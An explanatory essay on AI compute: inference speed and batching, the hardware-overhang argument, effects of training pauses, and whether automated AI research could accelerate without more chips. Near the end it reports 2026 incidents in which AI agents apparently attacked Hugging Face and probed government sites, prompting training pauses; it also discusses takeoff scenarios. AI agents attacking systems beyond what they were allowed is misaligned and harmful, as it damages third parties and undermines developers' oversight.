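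Measured in words, 50 tokens a second is about six times as fast as a person thinks, but models often use many more tokens than a person would to solve the same problem. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR's one-hour tasks. Writing that many one after another at this speed would take between half an hour and five and a half hours. The real times are shorter because some of those tokens are input, which the model can read much faster than it writes.

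AI systems read quickly because a chip can process many input tokens together, but long texts still cause delays. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the wait for the first output token grows with the square of the text's length for GPT-5.6, so doubling a long text makes the wait about four times as long. For Claude 5 models, the wait grows almost in proportion to the text's length.

### The trade between speed and cost

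Running a single copy wastes most of a chip's arithmetic capacity, because the circuits sit idle while the chip reads parameters from memory. Operators therefore process many copies together, called batching, so that the chip can read each parameter once and use it for every copy in the batch. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, different copies need different parameters, so the chip has to read nearly all of them for a large batch.

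Epoch AI's figures make it possible to calculate the trade for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s. Suppose B copies each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000. The time they need, in seconds, is roughly

5 + the larger of (2.9 + 0.0017 × B) and (0.0023 × B)

The 5 is the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds multiplied by 1,000. In the first bracket, the 2.9 is the time to read the parameters 1,000 times, which doesn't depend on the number of copies, and the rest is the time to read the copies' caches. The second bracket is the time for the arithmetic. Only the larger bracket adds to the total, because the chips can read and calculate at the same time.

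| Copies sharing the rack | Tokens a second for each copy | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 104,000 |
| 4,000 | 68 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 360,000 |

Going from 100 copies to 1,000 slows each copy by only a sixth and multiplies total output by more than eight. Beyond about 4,500 copies, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and adding more copies mostly slows down the others. Cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 makes each one about 3.4 times as fast but reduces total output to a thirtieth, so each token costs about 30 times as much.

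AI 2027 describes a similar tradeoff for its imagined chips. A thousand of them could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts the total number of tokens produced per second to about a fifteenth.

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, quotes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that by about 2027 a training cluster could run "millions of instances" of its model at 10 to 100 times human speed. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s has about 1,390 racks. With 1,000 copies on each rack, it could run 1.4 million copies of Kimi K2.6, each generating 104 tokens a second, about 12 times the speed of human thought. The low end of the prediction is therefore realistic for a model of this kind with fairly short texts. A hundred times human speed, or about 830 tokens a second, is far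 beyond what these racks can do.

Independent tests now measure this tradeoff with real workloads. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays recorded coding sessions and plots a system's total output per megawatt against the speed each agent gets. Nvidia reports that on this benchmark its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, at a set minimum speed. Older chips can reach high speeds only with very small batches, so the gap widens as the required speed goes up, and the 20-fold figure does not apply to every use.

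### Ways to make a single copy faster

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Checking several tokens takes hardly longer than writing one, because the chip reads the parameters only once and has arithmetic capacity to spare. Epoch AI estimates that good versions make writing three times as fast for a given batch. If that applied to the 100 copies in the table, each would write about 370 tokens a second. Total output increases only 1.6- to 2-fold, because speculative decoding does not speed up reading the input. The technique also helps little when the batch is so large that the arithmetic circuits are already busy.

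Other designs avoid the memory limit by storing parameters on the processor itself, in memory called SRAM. Cerebras makes one such chip, the WSE-3, which is the size of a whole silicon wafer. AI 2027 lists its memory bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes a second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than ordinary memory, and the whole wafer holds only 44 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6 takes 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it would need 12 wafers, at an estimated $2 million to $3 million each. A set of 72 GB200s costs about $2.4 million to $3 million at Epoch AI's prices and has room for the model and thousands of caches.

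Groq's chips use SRAM too, but each holds much less of it, so a large model must be spread across hundreds of them. They reached about 300 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024. That year, Cerebras reported 969 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time. Both companies remain small. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) says their chips serve special niches while Nvidia "keeps the general case", and reports that Nvidia acquired Groq in December 2025.

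By 2026 developers were selling speed as a separate product. In February Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which it said wrote up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the usual price. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that it said ran at more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. Ordinary GPUs have also become faster. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, Blackwell'e fark attı* gives Nvidia's figure of 215 tokens a second per user for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on a GB300 rack. These figures come from the sellers and cover different models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They do suggest that a very large model can reach 200 tokens a second on standard hardware, while 1,000 has usually required a smaller model, special chips or both.

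Data centres may end up using different kinds of chips for different parts of running an AI system. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that no single design suits all of AI agents' tasks, because they differ widely in how much arithmetic they need for each byte read from memory. For example, reading a long document mostly needs arithmetic, while writing a long answer mostly needs memory bandwidth.

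### What ten times as many chips can do

A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of a model, because the copies hardly depend on one another, but it cannot make one copy run ten times as fast. A model generates tokens one at a time, and each token requires running the model's layers in order. Splitting a layer among more chips shortens the calculation but not the time the chips spend exchanging results, which soon accounts for most of the total time.

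More copies help most with work that consists of many separate tasks, such as answering customers, translating documents or checking thousands of programs for security flaws. They also help with a single hard problem if someone can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

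With 44 copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gains are smaller, and more attempts don't help with problems the model can never solve.

Copies help less when one step depends on the result of another. If a share p of a project can be divided among n copies and the rest has to happen in order, the project takes

(1 − p) + p ÷ n

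of its original time, a formula known as Amdahl's law. If 80% of the work can be divided, ten copies finish 3.6 times as fast as one, and a million copies finish only five times as fast. Dividing the work and putting the results together also takes time, which the formula ignores. Epoch AI argues that this could hold back even millions of automated AI researchers.

Faster copies help with work that cannot be divided among many copies, such as a long proof, a difficult bug or a plan in which each decision depends on the last. The gain is limited by any step that does not speed up with them. Suppose an agent repeatedly writes 300 tokens and then runs a program for one second. Each cycle takes 7 seconds at 50 tokens a second and 1.6 seconds at 500, so writing ten times as fast makes the agent only 4.4 times as fast. If the program takes an hour, as a small training experiment might, writing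 faster saves almost no time. A laboratory with many experiments to run could still use more copies to plan and analyse them in parallel, if it had enough chips left for the experiments themselves.

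## Does a large stock of hardware make a sudden jump in AI more likely?

A large stock of hardware can make a sudden jump in AI bigger, but it is unlikely to cause one. If a developer found much better software, it could run that software on a huge number of chips at once. A *hardware overhang* is a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software for them does. The idea predates large language models and fits them less well than the kind of AI it was developed for. Since 2023 people have also used it as an argument against pausing AI development.

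### The original argument

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular way of predicting human-level AI from hardware trends. The roboticist Hans Moravec and others had reasoned that computers as powerful as a brain would soon be cheap and software would follow within about two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) doubted that software would follow so readily. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and 20 times as many people worked in computer science, but AI had not improved nearly as much. The cause might be a shortage of insights, which depend on earlier results, so ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten.

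Shulman and Sandberg then asked how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, a period now usually called takeoff. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have little computing power left to run extra copies, so progress will at first be limited by the growth of hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it becomes powerful enough to run such an AI. Once the software exists, its developers can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Takeoff should therefore be more gradual if human-level AI arrives early than if it arrives late.

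Suppose developers can afford the hardware for one human-level AI today, but the software takes another 15 years. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, the same money will then pay for

2^(15 ÷ 1.5) = 1,024 copies

If AI chips keep improving at their recent rate of 30% a year, a fixed budget would buy only about 51 times as much computing power after 15 years (1.3¹⁵). Cheaper hardware would therefore create a much smaller overhang than it would have under the older trend, although higher spending can add to it.

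Salamon (2011) argued that if software arrives late, the available hardware might run AI systems far faster than human thought. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a "computing overhang" in which copies of an AI could soon outnumber humans.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea widely known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system

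Bostrom thought adding hardware would probably be easy. In the short term, twice the money would buy twice as many computers, and a project that ran on a single PC could get thousands of times more hardware for a million dollars. If many AI systems competed for the world's computers, the price of running another copy would rise until it matched what that copy could earn. Over several years, new factories would increase the supply. He also thought custom chips might give a one-off 10- to 100-fold gain. But he allowed that the first human-level AI might come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers and could not grow cheaply.

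AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the same two possibilities. With an overhang, the first powerful AI system would probably become many systems almost at once. Otherwise, it would be very expensive to run, and such systems would stay rare for a time.

A sharp takeoff of this kind requires three things. The software must arrive after the hardware has become plentiful. Its developers must be able to get that hardware quickly. Running more copies, or faster ones, must add a lot of power.

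### What people mean by an overhang

Researchers now use "hardware overhang" and "compute overhang" for several different things:

- **Many copies:** there is enough hardware to run a powerful AI system in large numbers as soon as it exists. This is the original meaning.
- **Larger training runs:** developers could quickly make their largest training runs much bigger. This depends on how many chips one developer can get, so the world's total stock matters less.
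- **Build-up during a pause:** hardware improves while developers are not allowed to train better models, so they can train much larger ones when the pause ends.

Some people claim only that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. That claim is not useful unless they specify which methods developers would use, because a small computer might be sufficient with good enough methods.

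A developer that already uses all its chips for training cannot do a larger training run, but when the current run ends, it can use the same chips to run many copies of the new model.

### Could a new model suddenly run in huge numbers?

The chips already sold by September 2026 could probably run 10 million to 50 million agents using leading models, but this does not mean that the next model will bring a sudden jump.

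One reason is that training today's AI models takes tens of thousands of chips, so developers often can't produce better software until they have the hardware to train it. In 2010 it was natural to imagine human-level AI as a program that people might finish writing at any time, however much hardware existed. The current situation is much closer to Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case.

Earlier models are also already using the chips. Rental prices rose sharply in 2026, which suggests that few chips were idle. If a developer replaces a million copies of one model with a model that does 20% more work on the same hardware, the developer's total output rises by 20%. In the original argument, output would go from nothing to the work of a million copies, because no useful AI existed before.

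A leading developer also could not increase its computing power a thousandfold by buying up more chips. OpenAI used an estimated 11% to 15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if it had taken over all the others, its computing power would have grown only seven- to ninefold, and long contracts made many of those chips unavailable. Bostrom's exception describes the present situation well. Developers have also already made most of the switch to custom chips, which he expected to give a one-off gain.

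*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, anticipated part of this. One commenter argued that if extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers will probably have used it before their AI reaches human level. Another pointed out that an overhang provides a one-off gain, since a developer can put idle hardware to use only once. To keep accelerating, AI would have to improve its own software or help make more hardware.

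The computer scientist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think gradual growth offers little protection. In "Isn't it important to race ahead because of 'hardware overhang'?", an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but still too fast for other animals to adapt to. Similarly, an AI that needed much of the world's computing power could discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand AI systems smarter than humans and thinking thousands of times faster.

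Thresholds can arise even when AI improves smoothly. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and a single error at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job in

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

of attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 61%. If that improvement came from a single new model, a developer could replace a million copies that usually fail with a million that usually succeed. The larger the stock, the more this would matter.

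It is unclear how common such thresholds are. The length of software tasks that models can complete has grown fairly steadily for years, which is evidence against one big threshold for all work. Models can also check and correct their own mistakes, so many jobs don't depend on getting every step right the first time. But current models still fall short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, and a later model might reach that standard for many jobs at about the same time.

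Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that when training ends, the developer can use the training chips to run the new model. The effect is limited if other models already run on most of the developer's chips. Suppose half of a developer's chips run existing models and an eighth are training a new one. Moving the training chips to inference increases the number of copies the developer can run by a quarter.

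The number of copies also depends on what each one costs to run. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles at a lower-compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. A new ability can therefore first appear in a form too expensive to use widely. Developers may then take months to bring down the cost, which gives people some time to anticipate wider use.

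To show how much room there is for improvement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small city with a person, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. However, a data centre runs many copies of a model at once. A rack of 72 GB200s draws about 150 kilowatts, including its servers and networking, and can run about 1,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 with fairly short texts:

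150,000 ÷ 1,000 = 150 watts per copy

This is close to the roughly 100 watts an active person uses. The model is still much less capable than a person at many jobs, and training it took a lot more energy, so there may well be room for large gains. But comparing a whole data centre with one person exaggerates the possible gains.

Even with many copies of an AI, other limits may slow progress. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from December 2018, points out that some algorithms are hard to divide among many processors and that physical experiments take time however fast an AI thinks. The essay is right that these limits make a takeoff within days unlikely, at least where progress depends on experiments or new factories. They are a weaker argument against a jump in software work, because copies can do much of that work separately and test it quickly.

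The original argument would apply again if someone discovered a method that needed far less compute than today's. Chips bought to train and run today's models could then run many more copies of the new system than of today's models. A larger stock of chips would therefore make takeoff faster, even if all the chips were already in use before the discovery.

### Could developers suddenly train much larger models?

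*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* also argues that developers would not leave useful hardware unused for years. A promising AI system would already be running on about as much hardware as its developers could get, and testing and adjusting it at that scale would take time.

The history of the transformer shows that developers sometimes do leave hardware unused. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and trained their larger version on eight GPUs for three and a half days, which took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-4's run, completed in 2022, was larger by a factor of

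(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 870,000

Part of this increase came from better chips, but much of it came from spending more money on a single run. Companies could have afforded far larger runs in 2017 but didn't yet know they would be worth the cost. This left a large overhang, in the sense of room for bigger training runs. Developers took about five years to use it because they had to raise money, build clusters and learn how to train larger models.

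Developers have much less room to enlarge their training runs suddenly today. A developer whose largest run uses an eighth of its chips could make that run about six times as large and still serve half its customers. That increase equals about 14 months of growth at the recent rate of 4.5-fold a year. If OpenAI had somehow combined all the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, it could have made its largest run 53 to 73 times as large.

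On the scale that Ho and colleagues use to compare models, a sixfold increase in training compute adds about 0.3 units, a little under a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The improvement would be noticeable but smaller than the jumps in most overhang scenarios. The developer would also need about 2.4 times as much training text, or a good substitute. A larger jump is possible if some important ability appears only above a certain scale, but nobody can reliably predict such a threshold from small runs.

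### The argument that a pause stores up a jump

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the idea in February 2023 to argue for developing AI soon. In a blog post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for powerful AI to arrive early and then improve slowly. He argued that an early arrival would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be "less of a compute overhang," and that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt.

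The following month, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman's reasoning is also an argument against such a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with an imaginary five-year ban on AI progress. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Capabilities then rise very quickly until they catch up with the earlier trend. Safety researchers have less time to study each generation of models, and society has less time to adapt.

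The argument depends on hardware improving at about the same rate whether or not AI does. This was more plausible when demand for chips came mainly from PCs, phones and games. Since then, AI has driven much of the growth. The measured stock of AI chips grew about 50-fold between March 2023 and the end of 2025. If spending on these chips had stayed constant, better price-performance would only have doubled the computing power bought each year. Developing AI quickly therefore increased the amount of hardware available for a later breakthrough.

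In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking investors for a project to expand chip production that could cost up to $7 trillion. OpenAI was also rapidly expanding its computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares say Altman's rush to build more hardware showed that his earlier argument was hollow. They see the argument as an example of AI executives using whatever might excuse racing ahead.

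A defender of Altman could reply that chips don't create an overhang if developers use them immediately. People then see each improvement as it happens, whereas developers could switch idle chips to a new model all at once. This reply works if AI keeps improving through larger versions of existing methods. It fails if someone discovers a much more efficient method, because developers can switch busy chips to a new model almost as easily as idle ones. Altman's change of plan shows only that he was either not much guided by the original argument or had stopped believing it, not that the argument was wrong.

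A more basic objection, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their developers want. They don't think building smarter systems as fast as possible will solve this. Some safety research has to proceed in steps, and a pause would give researchers time for them. The overhang argument against a pause therefore holds only if the harm from faster progress afterward would outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

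### A one-year pause, step by step

Suppose all developers stop training more capable models for one year. The stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold, its average rate from 2022 to 2025. When the pause ends, a developer with the same share of the stock trains a model for the same length of time as before. Its run can be

1 × 3.3 = 3.3 times

as large as its last one. But without a pause, the developer could also have trained a model 3.3 times as large by then. The pause lets it return to the earlier trend, but not go beyond it. If runs had been growing 4.5-fold a year because developers were also increasing their share of the chips, a 3.3-fold increase would leave the new run 27% smaller than the trend.

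Algorithms matter as well. If they normally make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by 3.3 × 3 = 9.9-fold in a normal year. The following table shows how far the first model after the pause would catch up, measured on a logarithmic scale:

| What happens during the pause | Growth in hardware | Gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Share of a normal year's progress |
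|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms improve as usual | 3.3× | 3× | 9.9× | 100% |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.3× | 1× | 3.3× | 52% |
| Chip shipments fall by half | 2.15× | 3× | 6.5× | 81% |
| Shipments fall by half and algorithms stop improving | 2.15× | 1× | 2.15× | 33% |
| Algorithms improve faster than usual | 3.3× | 4× | 13.2× | 113% |

Halving shipments reduces the growth of the stock from 3.3-fold to 2.15-fold, because additions fall from 2.3 times the original stock to 1.15 times. In most rows, the new model matches the trend or falls below it. It exceeds the trend only if algorithmic progress speeds up. Algorithmic progress could speed up if researchers used the chips freed from large training runs for more experiments, but they would lose the lessons they normally learn from large runs.

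A developer could also exceed the trend by using a larger share of its chips for the first run after the pause. Competition might push several developers to do this at once. But they could also do this without a pause, so a pause would at most give them a stronger reason to do it.

The step from one model to the next would still be larger than usual. If a developer normally releases a model every six months, effective compute grows about 3.1-fold between releases. After a full year's pause with normal progress in hardware and algorithms, it would grow 9.9-fold. The larger step is about 0.39 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 0.19 for the usual one, and is roughly 37% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. People would have had an extra year with the older model and less time to prepare for the next. The pause would not make any level of capability arrive earlier, unless one of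 the exceptions above applied.

Longer pauses could build up a larger stock of hardware, but they are also more likely to reduce chip orders. The next table shows the effect of a five-year ban that also stops algorithmic progress, as in AI Impacts' example. It starts from the estimated 42 million H100e sold by September 2026, with 26 million shipped in the previous year, and does not subtract retired chips.

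| Chip production during a five-year ban | Growth in stock | Gain from hardware, compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year | 119× | 76% |
| Shipments stay at their latest level | 4.1× | 23% |
| Shipments fall to half their latest level | 2.5× | 15% |

The first row is unlikely even without a ban, because new factories probably can't keep up that pace after 2027. During a ban, companies could still sell access to existing models, which use about half of OpenAI's compute, so demand for chips would not disappear. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers would also keep production going for a while. But investors would have little reason to pay for much more hardware if better models might not arrive for years. A short pause would leave most chip orders in place, but a long one would probably reduce them a lot.

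The result also depends on what the rules forbid. Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but allows research on algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit after three years would be as effective as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the ban began. Capabilities would keep rising despite the ban, and more companies would be able to afford a run near the limit. Regulators would have to lower the limit over time to stop capabilities from rising.

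### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for examples of overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The graphs came from a database of 135 entries, mostly covering costs and production, and from 21 case studies of sudden progress. To count as a good example, a technology had to stop advancing for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while an important input kept improving. When the interruption ended, the technology had to advance unusually fast until it returned to its old trend.

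The study found no example that fully matched. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very rapidly for two years, but it never quite reached the earlier trend before it stopped rising again. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, so the 24-year delay may partly reflect a lack of interest.

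Progress in optical cables looked much more like the graph of an overhang, stopping and then quickly catching up with the old trend. But a technical problem caused the pause. The next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, while most earlier generations had needed only one. This case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a government lifts a ban.

The study found no data on the cost of producing alcohol, which the United States prohibited from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the forum version of the study, has a comment about navies between the world wars. The US navy may have gone through something similar, but the other great powers' navies did not, and a navy's size depends more on politics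 than on technology.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Scientists agreed to a temporary halt on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, then resumed them under strict guidelines the next year. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled workers, who may be slow to return. Suppliers may also stop improving an input when they lose a major customer. This applies strongly to AI chips, since Nvidia now gets most of its revenue from data centres, whereas the makers of jet engines did not depend on racing cars.

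The study is useful evidence, but weaker than its several hundred graphs might suggest. Very few of the technologies seem to have had a complete outside interruption while their main input kept improving, so there were few chances to find an overhang. AI's main input has also grown much faster than that of most technologies. The study concludes that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible but should not be the default expectation, and that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. The calculations above support this for long pauses, which would probably reduce chip production. After a short pause, one larger step followed by normal progress seems more likely.

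### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 after safety incidents. OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks.

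OpenAI went further in September by pausing training of its latest models. It would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). By November Epoch AI was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, though this does not show when OpenAI trained it.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop important training and later restart it, even while its competitors continue. The pauses had not noticeably reduced demand for chips by November, when Nvidia forecast further revenue growth for the quarter to January 2027. But customers had placed many of the orders behind that forecast long before the pauses, and had little reason to expect the pauses to last.

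The pauses were too short to test whether hardware stores up a jump. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows by only

2.6^(2 ÷ 52) − 1 ≈ 3.7%

in two weeks. Using the extra chips for training would add less than 1% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Even six weeks would add only about 2%. Both effects are far too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between one model and the next.

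The pauses also covered only some companies and some kinds of training. OpenAI and Anthropic could use the affected chips for other work, and researchers elsewhere kept improving their methods. If either company's next model was unusually good, the cause could be a better algorithm, more post-training or a later release date. For a useful test, most leading developers would have to pause for a year or more and then publish the size of their first new training runs.

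## Could AI progress speed up without more hardware, or speed up the making of hardware?

AI systems could probably speed up AI research for a while without any extra hardware. How long they could do this depends on how much the research needs chips for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% a few months earlier.

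Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a sharp acceleration in which AI produces years' worth of AI progress in months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, the acceleration comes only from better algorithms, data and code, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A leading developer employs only thousands of people, but its chips could run the equivalent of millions of expert AI researchers if each needed no more computing power than today's models. However, a thousand times as many researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments, and running the AI researchers would also use some of those chips.

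### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and developers respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. A common formula, called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, gives the pace of research as

pace = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

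Here α is the weight of compute, labour includes the work of AI researchers, and ρ equals 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity. If compute stays fixed, extra labour can raise the pace without limit when the elasticity is 1 or more, but only up to a ceiling when it is below 1.

Set today's compute, labour and pace to 1, and give the two inputs equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and with compute fixed the formula becomes

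pace = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ labour)

Ten times the labour raises the pace 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour can more than double it. At an elasticity of about 0.83, ρ is −0.2. With unlimited labour the labour term shrinks to nothing, which leaves

0.5^(1 ÷ −0.2) = 2⁵ = 32

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
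| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | No limit |

The equal weights matter almost as much as the elasticity. If a developer spends its money efficiently, the weight of compute equals its current share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is about two thirds at the leading developers. With that weight, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.5, and the ceiling at 0.83 falls from 32 to

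(2 ÷ 3)^(1 ÷ −0.2) = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

### What the evidence says about the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have shifted heavily towards it. Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation

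ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The result was an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

They then tried a version in which only experiments close to the size of the largest models are useful. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute, so a developer can run fewer of them on the same chips. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they make the compute for experiments and for training go further in the same proportion. When Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the equation to allow for this, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve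 nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Epoch AI estimated, in a figure cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. The assumption also undermines the second version of the test, because it makes research compute a fixed fraction of the training compute that the equation controls for. Part of the near-zero result therefore comes from the assumption itself. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong."

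Other researchers at Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from a study of American manufacturing, which found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. They argued that with a value this low, a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved even tenfold. If labour and capital are weighted equally, the same value implies that unlimited labour could speed up research about sixfold.

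Tom Davidson answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he labels a rough research note. He points out that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automation could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. A survey he cites asked eight AI researchers to imagine that everyone at an AI company was as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

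Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the stock of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. Davidson notes that algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the extreme sceptical view that only experiments near that size matter. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute for research grew quickly throughout that decade.

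Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that a shortage of compute would not have much effect until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that the shortage would matter before then, because with 1,000 times the labour, research is already three times as fast at an elasticity of 1 as at 0.83. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

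### One burst of progress or a lasting acceleration?

Automation could make research much faster at first without making it accelerate afterwards. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on the *returns to research*, or r, which measures how much software efficiency improves when research effort doubles. If r is 1, efficiency doubles, and if r is 2, it quadruples. Suppose AI does all the research and each gain in efficiency lets developers run proportionally more AI researchers. Progress then keeps accelerating if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows because new ideas become harder to find.

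Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals span 0.4 to 3.2. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and leave out any limits from compute or data. In their calculation, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

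Fixed compute could reverse this result. If the elasticity is 1 and compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, extra labour has only a third of its usual effect. Ho and Whitfill find that this brings all their central estimates of r below 1. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, successive doublings would then take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months, each 46% longer than the last.

Even then, the arrival of AI researchers could cause a large burst of progress. If research labour suddenly rose 1,000-fold, total research effort would rise by a factor of

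1,000^(1/3) = 10

If the pace of progress also rose tenfold, the first doubling of efficiency would take about two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take longer, and the pace would return to today's after about six. Those six doublings, a roughly 64-fold improvement, would take eight or nine months, compared with more than two years at today's pace. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still speed up progress considerably.

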